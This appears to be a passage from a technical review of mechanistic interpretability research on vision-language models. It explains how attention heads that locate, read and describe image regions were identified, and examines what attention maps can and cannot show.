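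It makes sense that output tokens would be better for this task, because a head might look up the cat's position only while the model is writing the coordinates. Scoring heads on prompt tokens would miss that head. Prompt tokens might do better for a task with a one-word answer, since the last prompt token produces the answer.

Twenty heads are 2.6% of the 784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.7% of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Park and colleagues ran the same test on seven more models, built on language models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, InternLM, GLM and Phi families. Masking the top 20 heads reduced accuracy by at least 56 points in all eleven models, while masking 20 random heads never reduced it by more than 8 points. The abstract gives the largest loss as 80 points, but the paper's results show 85 for InternVL3-8B. With the top 20 masked, the models still wrote valid boxes but put them in the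 wrong places, which suggests that masking hadn't simply broken their ability to generate text.

However, the random heads are a fairly weak control. The top 20 heads in Qwen2.5-VL are all in layers 14 to 19 of 28, and Park and colleagues don't describe matching the random heads by layer or by how much they attend to the image. Heads selected by other methods are a stronger control. In the four models in the table, masking visual retrieval heads reduced accuracy more than masking the same number of localization heads, or of heads known for reading text in images.

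The heads also seem redundant, so testing them one at a time could miss them. In Qwen2.5-VL, masking the top head reduces accuracy by only about one point, masking the top five reduces it to 79%, and masking the top ten reduces it to under 10%.

**Other tasks.** The researchers masked the heads they had found on RefCOCO while the models answered questions from seven benchmarks, covering attributes, spatial relations, counting and mathematics with figures. Accuracy fell by 9 to 41 points across the four models. Masking random heads instead changed it by between −5 and +3 points. When a question asked for the colour of a tarp, one masked model's answer was that no tarp was visible. These losses are smaller than those for boxes, partly because many of the questions are multiple-choice and can be answered correctly by guessing. They still show that the heads are needed for more than writing coordinates.

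Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have different image encoders, projectors and training, but both started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The published lists of their top 20 heads have 15 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which both started from Qwen3-8B, have 18 in common. Park and colleagues also found heads in Magma-8B and masked the same ones in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, which also uses Llama 3. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. The most natural explanation is that these heads already did something similar for text, and training on images reused them.

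In the opposite direction, the borrowed heads reduced Magma's accuracy from 68.8% to 0%, while Magma's own top 20 reduced it only to 7.8%. A head's attention score is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the model depends on that head.

Scoring heads on five to ten examples with bounding boxes finds nearly the same top 20 as scoring them on 200, and using one random output token works about as well as using all of them. Memory can be a bigger problem than data, because fast attention code doesn't normally store the attention weights. Storing all of them for an image of 3,328 tokens took 34.6 GiB in InternVL3-8B, while keeping the fast code and recomputing only the rows needed for the score took 16.0 GiB.

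### Gaze heads

Masking a head shows that the model depends on it, but not that where the head attends determines what the model describes. Gandikota and Bau tested the second claim by forcing heads to attend somewhere else. They used comic strips with six panels in a row, which make it clear where the model should attend. They ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B.

To score the heads, they ask the model about each panel in turn, with the same question each time: what is happening in the first panel from the left, the second, and so on. In each of the six runs they record every head's attention from the last prompt token and add it up over the image tokens of each panel. Averaged over 500 strips, this gives a 6 × 6 matrix for each head, where $A_{k,j}$ is the attention on panel $j$ when the question is about panel $k$. The gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

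$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

Three hypothetical heads each put 0.6 of their attention on the image. The first always puts 0.5 on the panel the question is about and 0.02 on each of the others, so its score is 0.5. The second puts all 0.6 on the first panel whatever the question, and the third puts 0.1 on every panel. Both score 0.1. Spatial entropy can't rule out heads like the second, but the gaze score can, because it is measured by changing the question while keeping the image the same.

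The score uses raw attention and does not divide each row by its total. With that division, a head that put 0.006 of its attention on the correct panel and none on the others would get a perfect score, even though it hardly attends to the image.

Most of the 1,152 heads score below 0.05, and a few score above 0.5. Gandikota and Bau call the top 100 "gaze heads", and these are concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36. In a separate experiment, adding a "read in reverse" direction to the residual stream changed which panel the model picked only when the researchers added it in those same layers. The heads' attention also follows the model's narration. When the model describes the whole strip, their attention stays on the first panel during the first description and moves to the second within a few tokens of the text moving on. When the model describes the panels in reverse order, the attention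 moves in reverse too.

To point a head at a chosen panel, Gandikota and Bau change its attention scores before the softmax. They add a number δ to the score of every image token in that panel and subtract δ from the scores of the tokens in the other panels. They leave the scores of text tokens unchanged.

However, the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a large δ also takes attention away from the text. If a head gives equal scores to one text token, one token in the chosen panel and one in another panel, setting δ = 1 changes their weights to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. With δ = 10, the chosen panel gets more than 99.99% of the attention. The main experiments use δ = 10,000, so if the code follows this description, each redirected head attends only to the chosen panel.

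The researchers then asked the vision-language model what the main event in the strip was, while redirecting the heads' attention to each panel in turn. They did this for 500 new strips, for 3,000 cases in total. Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, judged which panel each answer described. When the 100 gaze heads were redirected, the answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 produced a match in 14.6% of cases.

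The result depends on how the control heads are chosen. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, across all layers, the figure was 38.6%. The scoring rule also lowers the controls' scores, because it counts an answer that redirection leaves almost unchanged as a miss, even if the answer happens to fit the chosen panel. These choices affect the size of the gap between gaze heads and controls, but the gap is large in every version.

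The result also depends on the number of heads redirected. With 5 gaze heads, 36% of the answers match, compared with 83.1% for 100 and 73.0% for 200. Redirecting all 1,152 heads produces gibberish, and only 0.9% of the answers match. Gandikota and Bau explain that the intervention overrides heads the model needs for fluent text. If the softmax in every head is concentrated on one panel, no head can attend to the question or the words already written. The 83.1% is a best case, because it is the peak over different numbers of heads, measured on the same strips, and the highest result among five wordings of the question, the lowest of which gave 64.7%.

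Redirection also works while the model is writing. The researchers switched the chosen panel every 50 tokens, in a scrambled order, and the order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with that order. The model still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3, as if it were reading from left to right, so something other than the gaze heads must track the numbering.

Localization heads do less well than gaze heads under the same intervention. Redirecting ten localization heads gives 24.3%, compared with 45.3% for ten gaze heads. With 100 heads, the figures are 60.2% and 83.1%. The two methods select mostly different heads. The comparison somewhat favours gaze heads, because Gandikota and Bau selected them with a test very similar to the one they used for evaluation.

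The same 100 heads, found on comics, also work on photographs from COCO. The researchers directed the heads' attention to an object's bounding box and asked the model to name the main object in "this part of the image", without saying which part. The model named the right object in 76.5% of 23,452 cases, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. Both figures were higher for large objects (80.3% and 36.6%), probably because the model would often mention a large object first anyway, and lower for small ones (61.7% and 18.6%). The small-object figures exclude boxes under 750 pixels in area, which cover too few image tokens to redirect attention to. The judge was told which object was the target when checking each answer, so it may have accepted answers that were too vague.

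Gandikota and Bau repeated the search in nine more models. The table shows selected results, using the number of heads that worked best for each model.

| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads (%) | Other heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
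| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

They conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of heads. This seems right for Bunny and probably for LLaVA-NeXT. The evidence for it is weaker for LLaVA-1.5-13B, because 39.0% is more than twice chance and nearly three times the control.

Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that gaze heads form only when developers train the image encoder together with the language model. They describe the encoders in the LLaVA models and Bunny as frozen, meaning unchanged by training on vision-language tasks, and those in the other models as trained. A frozen encoder might produce image tokens too diffuse for a head to pick out one panel. Bunny and Ovis are a useful comparison because they start from the same kind of encoder, frozen in Bunny and trained in Ovis, but they also use different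 language models and differ in many other ways.

The results on localization heads count against this explanation. Three of LLaVA-1.5's heads locate objects in RefCOCO with 86.5% accuracy, which they could not do if its image tokens were too diffuse to select a region. The shape of the comic strips may be part of the problem. Each strip is six times as wide as it is high, and LLaVA-1.5 takes only square images, so the researchers had to squash the strips until each panel was four image tokens wide. Testing LLaVA-1.5 on panels arranged in a 2 × 3 grid, or searching for its gaze heads on ordinary photographs, would help separate the effect of the encoder from that of the squashing.

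## What an attention map can and cannot show

All three rankings in the previous section start from attention weights. But a head can put most of its weight on the cat and still have little or no effect on the answer. It can also affect the answer through an image token that appears to lie on the wall.

### The size of the value vector

A large attention weight on a very short value vector moves almost nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector the head writes because of it. They take the measure from work on text models by Kobayashi and colleagues:

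$$c_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij}\, W_O v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a corner patch whose vector $W_O v_j$ has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a cat patch whose vector has length 2. Their contributions to the head's output have lengths 0.06 and 0.4. The corner patch is three times as bright as the cat patch on the attention map, although the cat patch contributes nearly seven times as much.

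This value-weighted attention needs no extra runs, and Gandikota and Bau used it to follow the gaze heads while the model described a strip. It accounts for the length of the vector each patch contributes but ignores its direction. If the cat's ear adds (3, 0) and its tail adds (−3, 0), each patch scores 3, even though the two vectors cancel and the head's output is zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later layer uses. Projecting the head's output onto the direction that separates "cat" from "dog" in the unembedding matrix gives the head's direct effect on the logit difference, but omits its indirect effects through later layers.

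### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so it must give weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. In language models, much of this weight goes to attention sinks, which are a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text.

Kang and colleagues, who also found localization heads, showed that some image tokens are sinks too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few image tokens draw a lot of attention whether the text token is "knife" or "cup". The residual vectors of these image tokens have extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533. So do those of the start marker and of the sinks in Llama 2, the text-only model that LLaVA's language model comes from. This suggests that LLaVA inherited the mechanism from Llama 2.

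The researchers score each token by dividing its entries in those dimensions by the root mean square of the whole vector and taking the larger absolute value. They classify a token as a sink if its score is 20 or more. The vector has 4,096 entries, so a score of 20 means that one entry accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length. The extreme values appear in layer 2 and last until the final layer. The dimensions differ between models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, they are 458 and 2570.

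Blocking attention from text tokens to the image sinks hardly changed the model's performance, but blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens clearly reduced it. The sinks also had much lower value-weighted contributions than other image tokens.

Location is a poor way to spot sinks, because most image tokens are in the background whether or not they are sinks. In Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. The remaining 6 to 10% of sinks lie on a labelled object, where a bright patch on the attention map is easy to mistake for grounding.

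Kang and colleagues also use sinks to select heads. They drop heads that put less than 0.2 of their attention on the image, then calculate the fraction of each remaining head's image attention that goes to non-sink tokens. The head from the earlier example, which puts 0.5 of its attention on one corner patch and 0.1 on the rest of the image, has a perfect spatial entropy of 0. But if the corner patch is a sink, the head's non-sink fraction is only 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17, far below the researchers' cutoffs of 0.5 to 0.9.

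They describe the weight on sinks as surplus that the model could put to better use. When they moved 60% of this weight to the other image tokens in the selected heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. But when they did the same in every head, the model scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. This is likely because many heads use sinks to write almost nothing, and moving the weight forces them to write image content where it does harm. The model may therefore need the weight on sinks even if that weight carries little information.

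### What an image token still contains

An attention map shows each image token's attention weight at that token's original position in the image, which assumes that the token still describes what was there. But the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, and the language model mixes it further. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) notes that in Gemma 3, image tokens can even attend to later image tokens.

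The assumption fails badly for a small number of tokens. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied image encoders in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), mainly DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output vectors had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background.

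The researchers then trained linear classifiers to predict various properties from a single token:

| Property predicted from one token | Accuracy, normal token (%) | Accuracy, high-norm token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet category of the image | 65.8 | 69.0 |

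A high-norm token has lost much of the information about its own patch and instead holds information about the whole image. Attention to such a token can mislead in the opposite direction from attention to a sink. If a head attends to a high-norm token on the bedroom wall, the map suggests that the head gets no information about the cat, but the token may well carry some.

Darcet and colleagues suggest that the encoder reuses redundant tokens to store information. To hold this information instead, they added a few learnable tokens called registers to the input and discarded them at the output. Encoders trained with registers no longer produced high-norm patch tokens, and their maps were smoother, but not always better for finding objects. For a method that finds objects using an encoder's features, registers raised the score on Pascal VOC 2007 from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but lowered it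 from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, which learns from captions as LLaVA-1.5's encoder does.

Someone who wants to explain an existing model can't retrain its encoder. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to particular neurons and removes them by editing those neurons' activations. The best way to find such tokens is to plot the token norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2% of each model's tokens with the highest norms as outliers, so it will find outliers even in a model that has no unusual tokens.

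In LLaVA-1.5-7B, grounding doesn't seem to depend on the image tokens with unusually long vectors. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens whose vector length was more than two standard deviations above the mean, about 1% of the total, with the average token. The model's success rate fell from 35.34% to 35.07% at writing bounding boxes and rose from 58.10% to 59.48% at naming objects.

Replacing only 1% of the tokens is a weak test, because even replacing the innermost tokens of the object, also about 1%, gave a rate of 34.71% for boxes, compared with 35.52% for a random 1%. Replacing that few tokens can still have an effect, since the rate fell to 31.54% when the tokens replaced were the 1% that a gradient-based method ranked highest. The result for InternVL-3.5 is more convincing, because the high-norm tokens made up 4% of each view and replacing them left the rate at 72.64%.

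### Right place, wrong answer

Even if a head reads useful information from the right part of an image, later layers can cancel or outweigh it. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with three legs, and the question is how many legs it has. One head attends to the legs and adds 2 to the logit of "three". If later MLP layers add 5 to the logit of "four", because dogs usually have four legs, the model answers "four" even though the attention map shows the head attending to the legs.

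*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers wrongly even though last-layer attention from the answer token falls on the altered parts of flags, car logos and three-legged animals. The paper attributes these errors to memorized knowledge. The heatmaps fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the heads attended to the legs and failed to extract the number.

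*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) looks for a statistical link between attention and correctness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Measures of the attention map's shape explain at most 8% of the variation in whether an answer is right, even for the heads that contribute most to the logits. A classifier trained on 11 such measures was right 52 to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. Attention does contain some signal, since a deeper classifier, trained in a separate test on a single architecture, ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time.

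The same study finds that attention is causally necessary for the answers. These findings are compatible because a model may need to attend to the dog's legs to count them and still attend to them when it miscounts. In that case, the map looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) connects these failures to an older dispute about text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two tests on models for tasks such as text classification and question answering. In the first, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes it, they compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient-based score and the change in the output when they removed it. The weights didn't correlate consistently with either.

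In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and replaced its attention weights. They either shuffled the weights or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. They found such weights in many cases, even when the original weights strongly emphasized one word. They concluded that it is misleading to show a heatmap as the reason for an output when a very different heatmap would have produced the same output.

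Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search chooses alternative weights separately for each input, whereas a real model computes the weights for every input with the same parameters. Jain and Wallace's test therefore does not show that any single trained model would produce all those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to give similar predictions with different attention, which is a much stricter condition.

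The second test matters for image tokens because neighbouring patches often look alike. If two patches on the cat have nearly the same value vector, moving attention weight from one to the other changes the map but barely changes the output. Fine detail in the map, such as whether a head attends to the cat's ear or its back, may therefore mean very little. Whether the head attends to the cat or the wall probably means more, since their value vectors usually differ more.

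The poor correlations that Jain and Wallace found apply less directly to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their models had a single attention layer close to the output, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B has many heads in each layer. Removing an image token affects every head that attends to it, so there is no reason to expect the effect to match the weights of any one head, even if that head is important.

### How far the selection rules agree

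If attention weights reliably identified the heads that do the grounding, different rules for scoring heads by those weights should pick roughly the same ones. Gandikota and Bau compared three rules on Qwen3-VL-8B: their own gaze score, the rule for localization heads, and a rule for "image heads", which ranks heads by how far their total attention to the image exceeds the average in their layer.

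| Heads in common | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and image heads | 0 | 43 |
| Gaze and localization heads | 1 | 26 |
| Image and localization heads | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 0 | 13 |
| Expected by chance, for any pair | 0.1 | 8.7 |

The rules' top-100 sets of heads overlap three to five times as much as chance would predict, but someone who studies only the top ten would study almost entirely different heads depending on the rule.

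The amount of attention a head puts on the image is a poor guide to which few heads most affect the answer. Redirecting the attention of the top ten image heads to a chosen panel made the answer match that panel in 10.0% of cases, about the same as for control heads (9.8%) and well below gaze heads and localization heads. With 100 heads redirected, the match rate for image heads rose to 69.0%, higher than for localization heads.

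Some of the disagreement may come from how Gandikota and Bau adapted the localization rule. According to their description, they average each head's map over all six panel questions and all the strips before calculating the spatial entropy, instead of calculating it for each sample. A head gets a higher gaze score if its attention moves from panel to panel, but averaging hides this movement. Repeating the comparison with a separate entropy for each question would show how much the averaging matters.

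Park and colleagues also found that masking localization heads, whose maps locate objects well, hurt grounding less than masking visual retrieval heads. A head's map can therefore show where an object is even if the model does not depend much on that head. The comparison favours retrieval heads, however, because Park and colleagues chose them using the correct boxes and the tokens the model uses to write its answer.

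### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to deal with mixing by combining the maps of several layers. At each layer $l$, it averages the attention matrices of the heads to get $\bar{A}^{l}$, in which each row holds one token's weights. It then adds the identity matrix $I$, rescales the rows so that they add up to 1, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A}^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{l} + I\right), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{L}\,\tilde{A}^{L-1} \cdots \tilde{A}^{1}$$

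The identity term represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. Suppose a wall token attends only to a cat token in layer 1, and the answer token attends only to the wall token in layer 2. In each layer, every other token attends only to itself. Rollout gives the answer token a weight of 0.5 on itself, 0.25 on the wall and 0.25 on the cat. The ordinary attention map for layer 2 would show the wall but not the cat. Without the identity term, rollout would put all the weight on the cat and ignore what the wall token keeps from its own vector.

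The order of multiplication matters, because reversing the two layers in this example drops the cat's weight to zero. Yang and colleagues use rollout on Gemma 3's image encoder to see which parts of an image each image token draws on, averaging only the most focused heads in the last few layers. The product in their paper starts with the earliest layer, which is the wrong order if the rows are queries, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.

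Rollout can suggest where an image token's information comes from, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. It ignores value vectors and MLP layers, so an attention sink that contributes nothing can dominate the result. It also weights the residual stream and the attention output equally in every layer, regardless of their sizes, so after ten layers the identity term alone preserves only 1/1,024 of a token's weight on itself. Real image tokens seem to stay closer to their patches than that, since replacing the tokens on an object ruins the predicted box, while replacing random tokens has little effect.

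Averaging attention over all heads can also make a pattern that comes from a few heads look like a property of the whole model, which makes a circuit harder to find. Park and colleagues found that the average attention of all the heads in a model concentrated on the right object, but most of that concentration disappeared when they left out the top 20 retrieval heads.

### Changing the attention

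To find out whether the model uses what a head reads, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that such changes can be unrealistic applies to the gaze-head experiments too, because forced attention weights may be unlike any the model would compute itself.

Gandikota and Bau checked this by varying δ, the number they add to the attention scores in the chosen panel and subtract in the others. With δ = 1, 33.2% of answers matched the chosen panel, compared with 4.5% for control heads. With δ = 10, 79.8% matched, close to the 83.1% they got with δ = 10,000. They conclude that a far softer intervention works nearly as well. But δ = 10 isn't really soft, because it multiplies the odds of attending to a token in the chosen panel rather than one in another panel by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. With δ = 1 the odds change by a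 factor of 7.4, which a head could plausibly produce by itself, and answers match the chosen panel at about twice the chance rate. The gaze heads therefore still affect the answer at δ = 1, but control it much less.

Masking a whole head avoids having to choose where it should attend instead, but removes everything the head writes, including information it read from the text. Blocking only the head's attention to the cat's tokens tests more narrowly whether the head uses them. However, the softmax then moves that weight to other tokens, so some of the effect may come from what the head reads there.

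## Patching attention heads to find which ones matter and how they connect

Blocking attention, known as attention knockout, also works on many heads at once, so it is a quick way to find the relevant layers before testing heads one by one. Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped every token after the image from attending to the object's image tokens, four layers at a time. In the LLaVA models, blocking early to middle layers hurt both naming and locating the object, while blocking later layers had little effect. In InternVL-3.5, the largest losses came from blocking middle to later layers. Blocking a single layer did less damage, especially to naming, so these models probably gather information about an object over several layers.

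Knockout shows when the text tokens read the object, but not which heads are responsible. The researchers therefore patched each head separately at the prompt tokens, using 50 of their object-removed pairs. They scored each head by its mediation fraction, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. Nearly all heads scored close to zero. Most of the exceptions were in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL-3.5, which roughly matches the knockout results.

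Naming and locating share only two of their ten highest-scoring heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks rely on largely distinct heads. However, the tasks overlap much more in their top 50 heads, sharing 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version and 18 in InternVL, compared with about two expected by chance.

### Does the model name an object before it locates it?

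To check that the high-scoring heads are necessary, the researchers set these heads' outputs to zero, starting with the top-ranked heads and removing a growing share. Box accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of heads with scores near zero. They infer that the model identifies an object before locating it from the knockout results and from the sharp drop in box accuracy when they removed the top heads for naming.

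The evidence for that order is only suggestive. Because the two rankings overlap, removing the top naming heads also removes some of the top locating heads, so the boxes would get worse whichever step came first. Removing only the naming heads that don't rank highly for locating would be a cleaner test. Checking whether the model can still name objects without its locating heads would also be cleaner, but the ablation results cover only box accuracy.

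### What the predicted box follows

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested what determines the edges of a predicted box by enlarging objects. They copied randomly chosen object tokens into the ring of tokens around the object, so a cat's ear might appear below its paws. The predicted boxes grew to match, and grew further with a second ring. The researchers call this containerization, meaning that the object's tokens together mark out a region, and their arrangement inside it matters little.

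If that is right, shuffling the tokens within the object should leave the box alone. The table shows the success rate at writing boxes.

| Image tokens (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35.34 | 46.98 | 72.64 |
| Shuffled within the object | 35.30 | 45.20 | 37.70 |
| All shuffled | 1.90 | 0.30 | 4.70 |

Shuffling within the object reduces LLaVA's accuracy slightly, but InternVL loses nearly half its accuracy, even though the paper describes the loss as slight. Containerization therefore explains InternVL's boxes much less well. Naming hardly changes in any of the three models.

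One possible explanation is that InternVL has more precision to lose. The score averages results at three IoU thresholds, so a model whose boxes always reached 0.5 but never 0.7 would score 33%. LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore get most of its score from rough boxes, but InternVL must reach 0.7 in more than half of cases to score 73%. After shuffling, InternVL may still find the object but not its exact edges. Separate results for the three thresholds would help settle this.

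### An image pair with five possible answers

A mediation fraction computed from photographs with the object removed measures how much a head matters, but not whether the head carries information about the object's presence, identity or location. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed image pairs in which each kind of information leads to a different answer.

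They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a shape and a letter inside it, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model has to produce the letter at the colon. Each experiment copies something from a source run into a target run. Here is a pair built to their rules:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Correct answer |
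|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star | A |
| Source | circle, W | square, X | heart, Y | star, Z | heart | Y |

After a patch, the target run's answer reveals what the patch carried:

- **A:** nothing that affects the answer.
- **Y:** the source's finished answer.
- **B:** the source's request. The model looked for a heart in the target image.
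- **D:** the source's layout. The model looked for a star where the source image has one, in panel 4, and read the target's letter there.
- **C:** a location. The source run had worked out that the answer was in panel 3, and the model read panel 3 of the target image. Gandikota and colleagues call this a resolved pointer.

With an ordinary pair of photographs, the last three would be hard to tell apart.

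They also selected and tested heads on different pairs, because the best few of a thousand heads will look somewhat better on the pairs used to select them than on new ones. They patched each of the 1,152 heads alone on 200 pairs and ranked them by how much the patch favoured the expected letter. They used 100 other pairs to decide how many top heads to patch together, taking the smallest number that worked in at least 80% of cases, or the number that worked most often if none did. They report results on 500 further pairs, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

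### From the question to the right panel

Patching the whole residual vector at the colon, one layer at a time, shows roughly when each kind of information appears there. With patches up to layer 20, the model still answers A. From layer 23 to 29 it tends to answer C, most often at layer 24 (78.6% of cases), so by then the vector holds a location. From layer 30 it answers Y, because the vector already contains the answer letter. At the word "star", the same patching transfers the request in early layers and, less reliably, the location around layer 20.

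The head searches then found four groups:

| Group | Heads | Layers | Token | What they patched | Effect | Cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 16 | 15–21 | shape word | outputs | moves the location | 85.9 |
| Relay | 16 | mostly 19–23 | colon | values read from the text | moves the location | 87.5 |
| Gaze | 32 | 19–34 | colon | queries | moves the location | 74.0 |
| Language | 16 | 19–35 | last prompt token and answer | outputs | changes the language | 95.3 |

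Random heads produced these effects in at most 0.1% of cases.

**Binding heads** match the requested shape against the image. The request should be in their queries and the layout in the image keys, so the researchers patched the two separately. Patching the queries of eight heads at the shape word made the model answer B in 81.0% of cases. Patching in the source image's keys for eight heads made it answer D in 83.1%, and patching queries and keys together made it answer C in 95.0%.

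In Qwen3-VL, four heads share each set of keys, so overwriting the keys would disturb all four. For the key patch, Gandikota and colleagues therefore recomputed only the chosen head's attention scores.

Replacing only the binding heads' values with those from the source image left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. The heads kept their own queries and keys, so they still attended to panel 1, but the values there now came from an image with a different shape and letter. Since the answer rarely changed, the heads must pass on the panel's location rather than its contents.

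**Relay heads** bring that location to the colon. To patch only what such a head reads from certain tokens $S$, the researchers kept its attention weights and swapped the values:

$$\text{output}' = \text{output} + W_O \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the target run's value at token $j$ and $v'_j$ is the replacement. When the relay heads read only the shape word this way, the location moved in 47.3% of cases. The question mark alone gave 9.9%, and no other single token gave more than 0.2%.

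The researchers tested whether the binding heads feed the relay heads, because showing that each group moves the location doesn't prove that they are connected. They patched only the binding heads in one run, then copied the relay heads' values from that run into an otherwise unpatched one. The location moved in 89.0% of cases, as often as when they patched the binding heads directly. In the reverse test, they kept the binding patch but restored the relay heads' original values, and the model returned to its original answer in 99.8% of cases. Together, the tests show that the binding heads affect the answer almost entirely through the relay heads.

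### Reading the panel and choosing the language

**Gaze heads** use the location to read the image. Patching the source image's values into these heads made the model answer W, the letter the source image shows in the target's panel, in 93.7% of cases. The same patch on the binding heads had almost no effect, so the binding heads carry the answer's location and the gaze heads carry the content there. Holding the gaze heads' queries fixed cancelled the effect of the binding patch in 98.4% of cases.

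Blocking these 32 heads from the image at the colon still left 88.2% of answers intact. The researchers looked for backup heads at the colon but found none. The backup is an earlier route, in which the tokens between the shape word and the colon pick up the letter and pass it to the colon. Blocking this route alone left 96.4% of answers intact, but blocking both routes left only 2.6%.

A search based on removal would therefore have missed the gaze heads. Gandikota and colleagues tried such a search, in which they blocked each head from the image at the colon and ranked the heads by the damage. Blocking the top 256 heads together lost at most 2.5% of answers, and patching the queries of the top heads never moved the location. This is consistent with the large losses that Park and colleagues got from masking 20 visual retrieval heads, because they masked those heads at every token, which would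 also stop them from reading the image at earlier tokens.

**Language heads** make the answer match the language of the question. The researchers replaced the letters with plain coloured shapes and asked, in English, German, French or Chinese, what shape had a given colour. Patching in the gaze heads' outputs from a source run with a different image and language made the model name the source's shape in 82.0% of cases, always in the target run's language. Patching the language heads changed the language but never the shape. Holding the last three MLP layers fixed cut this effect from 95.3% to 0.9%, so the language heads depend on those layers to produce the word.

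This neat division is partly due to the simple images, and the heads used for letters are evidently not enough for drawings. With small drawings of objects, patching the same 32 gaze heads moved the object in only 9.8% of cases. A new search found 32 heads, 14 of them gaze heads, that moved it in 86.1% of cases.

### Keeping track of a list

When several panels contain a star, the model has to write several letters without repeating any. Before each letter, it has to work out its progress again from what it has already written. It can't keep a record and update it after each letter, because information from one token reaches later tokens only at higher layers, and the model would run out of layers after a few letters.

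Gandikota and colleagues tested three forms this progress could take. The source run had written letters from panels 2 and 4. The target run had written nothing, and its matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. They copied the residual vector at the source's last comma into the target's colon:

- If it means "two letters written", the model should skip two matches and answer from panel 3.
- If it means "panels 2 and 4 are done", the model should answer from panel 1.
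- If it means "done up to panel 4", the model should answer from panel 6.

At layers 13 to 18, the model answered from panel 3 in 78 to 91% of cases, so the comma first holds a count. At layer 20, it answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The researchers call this place in the image the cursor. The model almost never answered from panel 1 at these layers.

The binding heads also set the cursor. When they used keys from an image where the last written letter was one panel further right, the model skipped that panel in 84.2% of cases. When the comma couldn't attend to the last written letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases.

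The step that picks the next panel is much less clear. Three separate searches found no small set of heads that makes the choice, which seems to be spread over layers 20 to 25. The model's own mistakes also arise at this step. On strips of ten panels with seven matches, the model skipped a match at 3.2% of the letters. In every skip, the binding heads had attended most to the correct panel for the previous letter. But the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers.

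### Earlier work on visual binding

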